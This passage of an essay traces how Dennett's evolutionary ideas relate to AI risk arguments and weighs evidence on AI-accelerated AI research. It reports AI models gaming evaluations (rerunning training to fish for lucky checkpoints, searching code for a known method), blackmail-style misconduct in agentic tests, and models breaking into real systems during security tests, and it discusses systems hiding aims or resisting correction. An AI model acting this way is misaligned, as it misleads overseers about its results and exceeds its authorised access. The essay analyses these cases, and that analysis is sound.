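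Pope is right that contraception is weak evidence about how often AI training will go wrong. Natural selection can only discard its failures, whereas developers can train the same network on the cases it got wrong. But his objection doesn't remove the problem that different goals can produce the same behavior in training. Langosco's program went wrong through ordinary training, with no evolution involved. The researchers could reduce the problem by moving the coin in a small share of the training levels, but only because they knew to vary the coin's position.

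The safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues found that it worked well enough in conversation but didn't reliably carry over to situations where the model could act for itself, for example by sending emails. They first tried to fix this by training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in near-copies of the test, but that only reduced its rate of misconduct from 22 per cent to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

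A very different set of examples, in which a human user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice, did equally well with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour, while training on near-copies of the test did little to reduce misconduct outside it. This is probably because many different dispositions would lead a model to refuse blackmail in a familiar scene, and reasons rule out more of them than the refusal does. Natural selection cannot give reasons, so evolution is a poor model for training in this respect too.

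The experiments used older or smaller versions of Claude, and the researchers say they can't rule out misconduct in situations they didn't test. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Chen and colleagues' results are also somewhat encouraging, because the best methods their AI agents found worked in tests the agents hadn't trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But people had already identified all ten of the failures they studied and learned to measure them.

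Unanticipated failures are harder to correct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several incidents that summer in which Claude models, during security tests with some safeguards turned off, broke into real computer systems or took other unauthorised actions online. The company blamed both its own security practices and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He adds that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder for people to notice problems.

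Designers' aims therefore carry over to new situations only in part. Pope is right that developers can correct a network, but they can correct only the faults they find. Yudkowsky and Soares are most concerned about a future system that could hide its aims or resist correction, and experiments on models that do neither very well can't settle how likely such a system is.

Human use of contraception shows that a process can shape minds by one standard and produce minds that care about something else. The builders of Dennett's survival robot might have discovered the same thing. This argument doesn't require evolution and training to be the same kind of process, but how often the mismatch happens in AI depends on the details of training. Placing organisms and machines in one Design Space can't supply those details, and it may hide the differences Pope identified.

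### Competition among AIs

The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, takes evolution more literally. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AIs will undergo natural selection because they will vary, resemble earlier versions and spread more or less widely depending on their traits. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to adopt whichever AIs give them an advantage, and fears that these will often be the ones most willing to deceive people or gain power.

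His argument could succeed even if training worked perfectly. Suppose every developer gives its AIs exactly the aims it wants, but some developers want cautious systems and others want ruthless ones. The two kinds start equally common, and in each round companies copy the ruthless kind at a ten per cent higher rate because it earns more money. After fifty rounds there are about 117 ruthless AIs for every cautious one, though no AI has changed its aims.

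Hendrycks depends more on Dennett's kind of reasoning than Yudkowsky does, because his argument only works if selection operates in software as it does in living things. Software suits selection well in one respect: computers can copy a program exactly, so Orr's worry about blending doesn't arise. Dennett made a similar argument in 2023 when he warned that counterfeit people could reproduce.

Selection can act on AIs, but that doesn't tell us which traits it will favour. Foxes became tamer when people bred them for tameness, and customers may likewise prefer obedient AIs. Companies also have a reason to drop a system that gets them sued. Hendrycks thinks competition will often overwhelm such preferences, because a company that waits for a safer system may lose business to one that doesn't. He therefore recommends institutions that encourage cooperation, limits on what AIs can do, and more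 care over the motives people give them. Whether ruthless AIs would be copied more depends on what buyers, courts and governments reward. People can change those rewards, whereas wild animals have no comparable control over what selection favours in them.

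## Whether faster ways of designing keep producing faster ones

Hendrycks's argument needs only that people copy some AIs more than others. A separate worry is that AIs will help to design AIs that are better at designing the next ones, which writers on AI call recursive self-improvement. In Dennett's terms, each AI would be a crane that helps to build a faster crane.

Dennett saw no limit in principle to the number of cranes that could work in series. That doesn't imply runaway acceleration, because he made no claim about how quickly they could be built. If each new crane took ten times as long to build as the last, builders could keep adding cranes forever, but more and more slowly.

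### Eight years for the first crane

Suppose the first crane takes eight years to build, and each crane doubles the speed of all later work. The time needed to build the next crane then depends on how much work it requires.

| Work needed for each new crane | Years for the first five | Years for all of them |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | 8, 4, 2, 1, ½ | 16 |
| Twice as much | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | No limit |
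| Three times as much | 8, 12, 18, 27, 40½ | No limit |

In the top row, the builders would finish an unlimited number of cranes within sixteen years. No real process can do that, so the pattern must eventually break, but a great deal could happen before it does. In the middle row, the builders' speed doubles every eight years, which is ordinary exponential growth. In the bottom row, each crane takes longer than the one before, yet after 65 years the builders still work sixteen times as fast as when they started.

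If each crane needs *h* times as much work as the last and makes work *s* times faster, each step takes *h*/*s* times as long as the one before. The steps therefore get shorter only if *s* is greater than *h*, meaning that tools improve faster than problems get harder.

Small differences in *h* matter a great deal in the long run but are hard to see early on. If *s* is 2 and *h* is 1.9, each step is shorter than the last, and all of them together take 160 years. If *h* is 2.1, each step is longer than the last, and the total has no limit. Yet the fifth crane would take about six and a half years in the first case and almost ten in the second, a difference that anyone timing real projects could easily attribute to luck.

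The rule also assumes that a crane speeds up every part of building the next one. Suppose instead that every crane needs a one-year safety test that nobody can shorten. The steps in the top row become 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1½ years. They never fall below one year, so the builders end up much faster than they began, but their speed has a limit.

### Yudkowsky's jumper

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

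In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky distinguishes the things a process designs from the machinery that designs them. He points out that a cat is far more complicated than the rules of mutation, recombination and reproduction that led to it, yet cats did nothing to improve natural selection. Cells, DNA and sex were rare exceptions that did improve it, and he notes that biologists build their histories of life around such events.

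He thought human culture had the same structure. Writing and science let people build on one another's work, but people still have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. The person who discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, didn't acquire a brain that followed it. Yudkowsky compares this history to a search that jumps from island to island. Progress speeds up because good islands tend to lie near better ones, but the searcher's ability to jump never changes. An AI that could understand and rewrite its own program could improve that ability.

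He conceded that the AI would have to be good enough first, since a weak one would get no further than a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. He also called the argument reasoning by analogy, which could support qualitative predictions at best.

The argument gives a reason to expect *s* to be large, because a better designer speeds up every later step, but it is much less informative about *h*. Yudkowsky considered the objection that each equal improvement might take exponentially more rewriting. He answered that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and that each increment towards human intelligence doesn't seem to have taken exponentially longer than the last.

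That is weak evidence against the idea that improvements in intelligence rapidly become harder. Nobody has a unit for increments of intelligence, so we can't tell whether the later ones were as large as the earlier ones. The selection effect that troubled Shulman and Bostrom also applies here, since observers would find themselves in a lineage where the improvements had not become too hard. Progress might also be less smooth beyond the human level, even if the path from apes to humans was smooth.

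A reader of *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky's list of his positions, raised a more practical difficulty. The reader imagined a program that learns to make loops in computer code run faster. It can apply this trick to its own code, but then has nothing more to gain from it. Yudkowsky replied that he had made the same point about compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. A compiler that optimizes code can process itself and run faster afterwards, but it still produces the same translations, so a second pass gains nothing. For self-improvement to continue, each improvement has to help find the next.

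Another reader answered that a program clever enough to learn one such trick would probably learn others, each a little sooner than the last. He admitted that he couldn't prove how far this would go, because later tricks might be harder to find and less useful. Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the process took two years.

### Hanson's toolmakers

Hanson started from economics. Tools often help improve other tools, and sometimes a group of them improve together in what he called a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had been strong and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

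Robin Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to improve its own tools in secret until it can take over most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor that the plan might work. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed.

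Hanson doubted that a few more big ideas would have been enough for Engelbart to succeed. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of makers and users, so he expected important innovations to spread through whole economies instead of staying with one team. He thought the winners had a smaller lead in farming and industry than at the origin of life, mainly because information leaked more easily between competitors.

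Hanson estimated elsewhere that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, that farming economies doubled about every thousand years, and that industrial economies double about every fifteen. Within each period, doublings take about the same time, as in the middle row of the table. The large accelerations came between periods, when the doubling time fell abruptly.

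Hanson also objected to how Yudkowsky argued. He thought people should test an abstract theory on familiar cases, such as the growth of economies, before using it to predict something unprecedented. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools differed from human brains in what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. A mouse, for example, helps a programmer work without making the programmer cleverer.

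Hanson's rule is good because a theory that has never been tested against a detailed record can be made to fit almost anything. But the record he uses has only three large accelerations, and people had the same brains throughout the last two, so we can't learn from it what happens when the designer itself improves. Its best lesson is that the slow parts of the work often limit the gain from speeding up another part, which applies to AI companies as much as to Engelbart.

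The two men also disagreed about whether one team could leave everybody else behind, which is a separate question from how fast AI improves. Progress could keep accelerating across a whole industry, with each company copying the others' discoveries, and a single company could get far ahead while improving at a steady pace.

### Agents working alone

By 2026 researchers could test directly whether AI can do AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the published method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and cut off their access to the internet. Neither model had seen the published method.

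GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent if we ignore how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Even a useless method can look good this way by luck. If its scores are normally distributed, the best of twenty runs will on average be almost two standard deviations above its true score.

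Newer models did better, but they had probably already seen the human method. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of that method, and it searched the starting code for the method's name. Its score therefore can't show that newer models are better at inventing things. Astra still fell short of the original result, so having the idea wasn't enough to match it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the human method and abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments.

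In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on more open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that most tests use narrow tasks in which success is easy to check. They instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results, which suggests that good engineering wasn't enough to produce good research. However, two papers are a very small sample, and authors may favour answers like their own.

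Agents do much better when somebody else has defined success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each solution by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent over 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

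Anthropic also gives each new model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This is strong evidence that the tools have improved, but every model starts from the same slow code. Real researchers have to improve on code the last model already improved, so the test reflects *s* but not *h*.

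None of these results rules out a large acceleration, because an agent that can't finish a project alone may still save the people working with it most of their time.

### One shorter step

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied such a mixed team of people and AIs at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's researchers spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the tests, and is 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. They were confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models didn't explain the change. They tentatively credited AI with about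 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't fully check whether the gains will compound. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most directly on the question.

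Even if the estimate is exactly right, it describes one step that took about half as long as before. That fits the top row of the table and, equally well, a process that speeds up once and then settles at its new pace, as Hanson's economies did.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its combined index of AI tests began to rise 90 per cent faster around April 2024. That was roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. METR, whose comparison period begins at about the same time, treats progress over the next year and a half as having a single steady rate. So a new technique can nearly double the pace of progress without setting off further doublings.

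Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists other reasons a few good results could look like acceleration. A company that had fallen behind may have caught up. It may also have spent unusually heavily on training one model, which brings future progress forward but can't be repeated at the same rate every time. METR's wider evidence makes these explanations less likely for Anthropic, but only further advances can rule out a single jump.

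### Why ten times the labour might only double progress

Companies often describe their gains in terms of output. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa showed that the eightfold increase is consistent with very different gains in coding speed. AI might make coding at least 23 times faster while extra code is worth little, because other work holds researchers up. Or the gain in speed might be smaller and extra code worth more. Not all of Kwa's colleagues accept his assumptions.

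Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts instead from METR's finding and works backwards. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more training compute. To double overall progress, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and computing matter equally, progress in algorithms depends on √(labour × computing). With the same computing, going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
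3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. So after several months at the higher speed, the labour needed may be about ten times what it would be without AI.

Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times, which is close to her figure. But people often misjudge how much AI helps them, and the equal weights in the second step are an assumption. *My picture of the present in AI* works through similar steps in the other direction and estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up AI progress by only 15 to 20 per cent.

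Cotra concludes that progress could reach superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But the third step in her argument is also the best reason to doubt that it will compound. Before AI helped much, companies kept up a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more chips, which suggests that each gain was already taking more work than the last. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing to hold progress at double speed, and has to grow faster still to speed it up again.

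### The parts that stay slow

Computer engineers have a rule, Amdahl's law, for what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times faster. Speeding up 80 per cent of the work tenfold makes the whole job about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80 per cent took no time at all, the job would be only five times as fast.

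As ideas become easier to produce, testing them takes up a larger share of the total time. Anthropic has already run into this problem. Claude now writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and employees have far more ideas than they can pursue.

This weakens one of Anthropic's arguments. The company says its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, because people would set directions while Claude did everything else. Suppose choosing directions is 5 per cent of the work and people never get faster at it. Then the whole process could speed up enormously, but it could never become more than twenty times as fast.

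Claude may also learn to choose research directions. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a wrong direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The models had become better at spotting mistakes but were still far from matching researchers' good decisions.

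Computing power may be a harder limit to overcome than human judgement. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that better algorithms have recently contributed most of the growth in what models can do, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each. Even so, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

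*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so matching the previous year's performance takes about a sixth of the computing. Companies were adding chips and staff during the years it covers, so the figure doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve without them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that progress in algorithms depends on investment in computing. That assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so their model isn't evidence that one won't happen.

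### How to tell the cases apart

Most existing measures track either what AI can do or how much of the work it does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting the share of research that AI performs and how the company allocates its computing power. These measures would help locate bottlenecks. But even if AI did 95 per cent of the tasks, the pace could still depend entirely on the other 5 per cent.

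The deciding measurement is the time between equal improvements when the number of chips and people stays the same. If that time keeps shrinking, AI is improving faster than its problems are getting harder. Companies won't stop buying chips to run this test, so someone would have to estimate how much of each improvement came from new chips and staff. That requires figures on experiments as well as on training, and at least three successive steps, because two aren't enough to tell a single jump from a trend.

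A smaller version of the test, based on the nanoGPT speedrun, would be much easier to run. In the speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time, and each record builds on the last. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* treats it as a public record of cumulative work on one problem. In October 2024, a new method called Muon cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, and AI systems are credited with helping on four recent improvements. Researchers could give successive AI models the current record, the same chips and no access to later work, then time how long each takes to cut another 10 per cent. Because every model would begin where the last one stopped, the contest would capture how the problem gets harder as improvements accumulate, which Anthropic's speed test leaves out. However, methods that help a small model sometimes fail on a large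 one, and checking this takes computing power, the resource researchers are shortest of.

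## How much AI risk writers took from Dennett

An AI that helps to build a better AI closely resembles one of Dennett's cranes, but the resemblance doesn't show that anybody got the idea from him. The best test is the one he described for plagiarism, which depends on how easily two people could have arrived at the same thing independently. An invented person in *Who's Who*, for example, reveals copying because nobody else would have come up with the same entry. Anyone who knows some biology and engineering might notice that evolution and engineers both search among possible designs. The word "skyhook" would be much stronger evidence, because few people would use it for a miracle in biology unless they had seen it used that way in Dennett's work.

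The phrase "design space" is weaker evidence, because engineers already used it for the range of options open to them. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman published a paper called "Explorations in Design Space" in 1994, a year before Dennett's book.

A writer's own statement that an idea came from Dennett, or a citation of him, is better evidence of influence than a shared word. The citation has to be for the idea in question, since Dennett also wrote about consciousness, free will and religion.

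### What Yudkowsky said about his sources

In the abstract of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) says he is working within the model of the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. He took from them an argument about complicated organs. If an eye needs five separate genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene occurs in a fifth of the population, only one individual in 5<sup>5</sup>, or 3,125, would be born with a complete eye. The genes for a complicated organ therefore have to be nearly universal in a species before the organ can be much use.

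Six years later he used the same kind of reasoning when he drew humanity as a tiny dot in the space of possible minds. So one premise of that argument has a documented source other than Dennett.

The paper's long bibliography includes Dawkins, Moravec and Minsky but nothing by Dennett. It also lists several works by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who edited a book on the mind with Dennett in 1981, so Yudkowsky could have picked up some of Dennett's ideas indirectly.

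One remark in the paper does sound like Dennett. Yudkowsky says the spandrels of San Marco "are still holding the roof up". Gould and Lewontin presented the spandrels as by-products, and Dennett objected that they help support the dome. Yudkowsky cites only Gould and Lewontin here. He may have got the objection from Dennett or from somebody repeating it, but it would also occur to a reader who looked at a picture of the church.

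Yudkowsky's acknowledgements are a reason not to read too much into either a resemblance or a missing citation. He apologises to authors whose ideas he has "inadvertently duplicated". For example, while editing a draft, he found that the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou had already published one of the paper's main ideas, about how concepts draw on perception. Yudkowsky had arrived at the idea independently, and he credited Barsalou when he found out.

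Yudkowsky's fullest account of where he got the idea of an optimization process is *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a 2008 blog post. In 2002 he saw natural selection, which has to try everything out in reality, as the opposite of human intelligence, which can look ahead. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a device that makes a chosen outcome happen through a physical effect, without thinking or evolution. This third example led him to ask what all three had in common. His answer was that each squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

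The post doesn't mention Dennett. Dennett began with what evolution and engineering share and then named the exceptions, whereas Yudkowsky began with the contrast. In the post he still complains about people who call both processes "evolutionary", because he thinks they are almost completely different.

This is good evidence about how the idea seemed to him to arise, but weaker evidence about what he had read beforehand. He admits that his memory of those years is poor and that people who were there have already corrected him once. He also says he doesn't know whether he invented another argument he used in 2002 or read it somewhere.

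### Where Dennett appears in Yudkowsky's essays

Yudkowsky comes closest to cranes and skyhooks in *The Wonder of Evolution* (2007). If an intelligent agent designed nature, he asks, who designed that agent? He answers that evolution ends the regress by being "stupid and inefficient and working anyway". Dennett gives essentially the same reply to Paley, but Yudkowsky could have found it elsewhere. Hume had published the regress, Darwin had supplied the mindless process, and Dawkins had combined the two for a popular audience in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). Yudkowsky doesn't use the words "crane" or "skyhook", and the authority he quotes is the Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley.

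He does use the phrase "mind design space" in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, again without mentioning Dennett. His term covers only possible minds, whereas Dennett's Design Space includes designs of every kind.

*Beware of Stephen J. Gould* is harder to interpret as evidence of Dennett's influence. In it, Yudkowsky accuses Gould of misrepresenting evolutionary biology and names the people he trusts instead, including George Williams, William Hamilton, Maynard Smith, Robert Trivers and Dawkins. He doesn't mention Dennett, who had made some of the best-known criticisms of Gould. But he quotes Maynard Smith's verdict that other biologists found Gould's ideas confused, which comes from a review of Dennett's book in The New York Review of Books, and a letter by Tooby about the essays in which Gould attacked Dennett.

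Yudkowsky was therefore quoting from the dispute over *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. He could have found both passages without reading the book, or even the whole review, because they circulated widely among Gould's critics, but he had probably at least heard of the book.

Yudkowsky knew some of Dennett's other work. In *Belief in Belief*, also from 2007, he discusses a person who insists there is a dragon in his garage but has an excuse ready for every test that might reveal it. Yudkowsky explains this with an idea from Dennett's *Breaking the Spell* (2006), that people can think it is good to believe something and mistake this for actually believing it. He names Dennett and calls the idea the key insight. Since he was willing to credit Dennett at the time he was writing about evolution, the fact that his evolution essays don't mention Dennett is slightly better evidence that he didn't knowingly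 take their ideas from him.

In the published volume of the 2008 debate about self-improving AI, the bibliography that Hanson and Yudkowsky share lists dozens of works, including Williams's 1966 book on natural selection, but nothing by Dennett or Dawkins. This also suggests that they took little from Dennett, but it isn't conclusive, because most of the volume began as blog posts, and bloggers often use ideas without citing a source.

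### Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Hendrycks

Bostrom credits other people for the arguments that most resemble Dennett's. He and Shulman attribute the argument from evolution's success to Moravec in a joint paper. When he introduced the orthogonality thesis in 2012, he cited Yudkowsky's warnings against imagining artificial minds as human ones. *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of AI, quotes the statistician I. J. Good on machines that design better machines. These citations don't rule out a more general influence, but they give no reason to trace the arguments to Dennett.

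Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's research institute from 2011 to 2015, knew Dennett's philosophy well. He recommended *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett's 2003 book on free will, as an example of explaining a philosophical puzzle by describing the mental processes that make it seem puzzling. In 2017 he discussed Dennett's theory of consciousness in a long report on which animals and machines might have experiences. These documented influences concern free will and consciousness rather than Design Space.

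We can't tell from Hendrycks's argument that selection will act on AIs whether he followed Dennett or Lewontin. The argument looks like a direct application of Dennett's substrate neutrality, but Lewontin had already stated the conditions for natural selection in 1970, in terms general enough to cover any material. A writer could reach the same conclusion about software from either source. Dennett signed the statement that Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published, but that shows only that the two men agreed about the risk in 2023.

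### Blackmore's third replicator

Among people who have warned about machines, Dennett most clearly influenced the British psychologist Susan Blackmore. Five Books' *Daniel C Dennett* quotes her saying that *Consciousness Explained* (1991), and Dennett himself, had been "a massive influence" on her throughout her career, though she wasn't sure he had entirely convinced her. *Consciousness Explained* discusses memes, and her own book *The Meme Machine* (1999) developed the idea further than either Dawkins or Dennett had.

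In a 2008 lecture, Blackmore argued that a third kind of replicator was appearing, after genes and then memes, which human brains copied. Machines were beginning to copy, vary and select information themselves, and she called what they copied "temes", for technological memes. To explain why this had to lead to evolution, she quoted Dennett's description of Darwin's idea as a way to get design out of chaos "without the aid of Mind".

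Blackmore's warning follows from the fact that a replicator spreads if it gets copied, whether or not that is good for whoever copies it. She thinks memes drove the growth of the human brain, which made childbirth so dangerous that many women died. She feared that temes could likewise turn people into their servants and use up the planet's resources in building more machines to copy them. She also suggested that new replicators might destroy many of the civilisations that astronomers hope to find.

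Blackmore's argument holds only if machines do the selecting as well as the copying, and in 2008 people decided which programs to keep. They still make most of those decisions, though systems such as AlphaEvolve now select among thousands of programs using a test that people wrote. Her warning came fifteen years before Dennett remarked that counterfeit people can reproduce. He knew her work on memes, so by then either could have influenced the other.

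### The intentional stance

AI safety researchers have used another of Dennett's ideas, the intentional stance, much more openly. In a 1971 paper he proposed that we treat something as having beliefs and goals whenever that is a good way to predict its behavior. We can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing how its circuits work, whereas a falling stone is easier to predict from physics.

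*Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau and colleagues including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, expresses Dennett's intentional stance mathematically and names him in the first sentence of its abstract. The paper describes the same system both as a device that converts inputs into outputs by a fixed rule and as an agent that pursues a goal, then uses Bayes's theorem to work out which description the system's behaviour supports. If an object in a simple grid moves directly to one square from many starting points, going round any obstacles, the agent description becomes more probable. A method like this could help researchers detect goals that a machine's designers had not intended.

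In 2020, Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, listed books that shaped his thinking. *My intellectual influences* includes Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* and *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, but not *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. It also includes two books by Dawkins. Ngo said his first strong influence was Yudkowsky, but worried that some of his account might be "post-hoc confabulation". That could be true of anyone's list of influences, including Yudkowsky's.

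### Older sources for the same ideas

Most of the ideas Dennett and the AI risk writers share were in print before 1995. In 1962 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, told a story about two watchmakers, and he reprinted it in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). Each watch has a thousand parts. Tempus must assemble a watch in one go, because it falls to pieces if the telephone interrupts him. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and joins these ten at a time, so he loses only the unit he is working on when he is interrupted. If each man has a one per cent chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part, Tempus takes roughly 2,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

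Simon used the story to explain how complex organisms could evolve in the time available. He also applied it to human problem-solving, in which people keep partial results and build on them. His argument, which covered organisms, artifacts and minds, is very close to Dennett's Principle of Accumulation of Design.

In *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975), the computer scientist John Holland used one mathematical theory to describe both breeding populations and computer searches. Sloman set out the task of describing "the space of possible minds" in a 1984 paper, and Yampolskiy begins his survey of that space with Sloman rather than Dennett. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed us at all intellectual work could design still better machines, since designing machines is intellectual work. Yudkowsky credits this thesis to Good in *New report*, a 2013 announcement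 of his paper on the subject.

These works show that the ideas were available, but not that every later writer had read them. Neither Yudkowsky's 2002 bibliography nor the one for the debate lists *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Holland's book or Sloman's paper. The best-documented alternatives to Dennett as Yudkowsky's sources are Tooby and Cosmides, Good, Moravec, Dawkins and the engineer Eric Drexler.

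Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) comes closest to Dennett's whole frame. It applies variation and selection to molecules, organisms, technology and ideas, taking memes from Dawkins, and considers machines that would speed up engineering. Yudkowsky has said the book helped make him a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to extend human abilities, and the debate volume cites it. Dawkins's *Climbing Mount Improbable* (1996), which Yudkowsky cited in 2002, describes a museum of all possible shells, arranged by three measurements of how a shell coils. A reader could get a good idea of a design space from that description without reading Dennett.

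| Idea | Earliest source found | Dennett's version | Later version | Evidence that it came from Dennett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theory of design for organisms, artifacts and minds | Simon, 1962 | Design Space | Yudkowsky's optimization processes | Resemblance; Yudkowsky gives another origin |
| A space of possible minds | Sloman, 1984 | Minds as part of Design Space | Yudkowsky's map of minds | Resemblance and a common phrase |
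| A mindless process ends the regress of designers | Darwin, 1859 | Cranes without skyhooks | *The Wonder of Evolution* | Resemblance |
| Machines that design better machines | Good, 1965 | Cranes that build cranes | Recursive self-improvement | Resemblance; Yudkowsky credits Good |
| Evolution's success as evidence that AI is possible | Moravec, 1976 | Minds from mindless processes | Shulman and Bostrom's analysis | Resemblance; they credit Moravec |
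| Selection in any material | Lewontin, 1970 | Substrate neutrality | Hendrycks's selection among AIs | Resemblance |
| Ideas as replicators | Dawkins, 1976 | Memes | Blackmore's temes | Her own statement, and a quotation for this idea |
| Goals as a way to predict a system | Dennett, 1971 | The intentional stance | Orseau and colleagues' test for agents | Citation for this idea |
| Belief in belief | Dennett, 2006 | The same | Yudkowsky's dragon essay | Citation for this idea |

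The direct influence of *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* on Blackmore is documented, but the evidence shows only that the other writers' arguments from evolution resemble Dennett's. Dennett probably helped shape the general outlook of Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, since both credited him on other subjects and both explain minds without anything like a skyhook. Some of the resemblance also comes from Dennett's reading in AI. He took examples from Samuel's checkers program, Minsky's search through simple processes, and Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, so it isn't surprising that people who started from AI had similar ideas.
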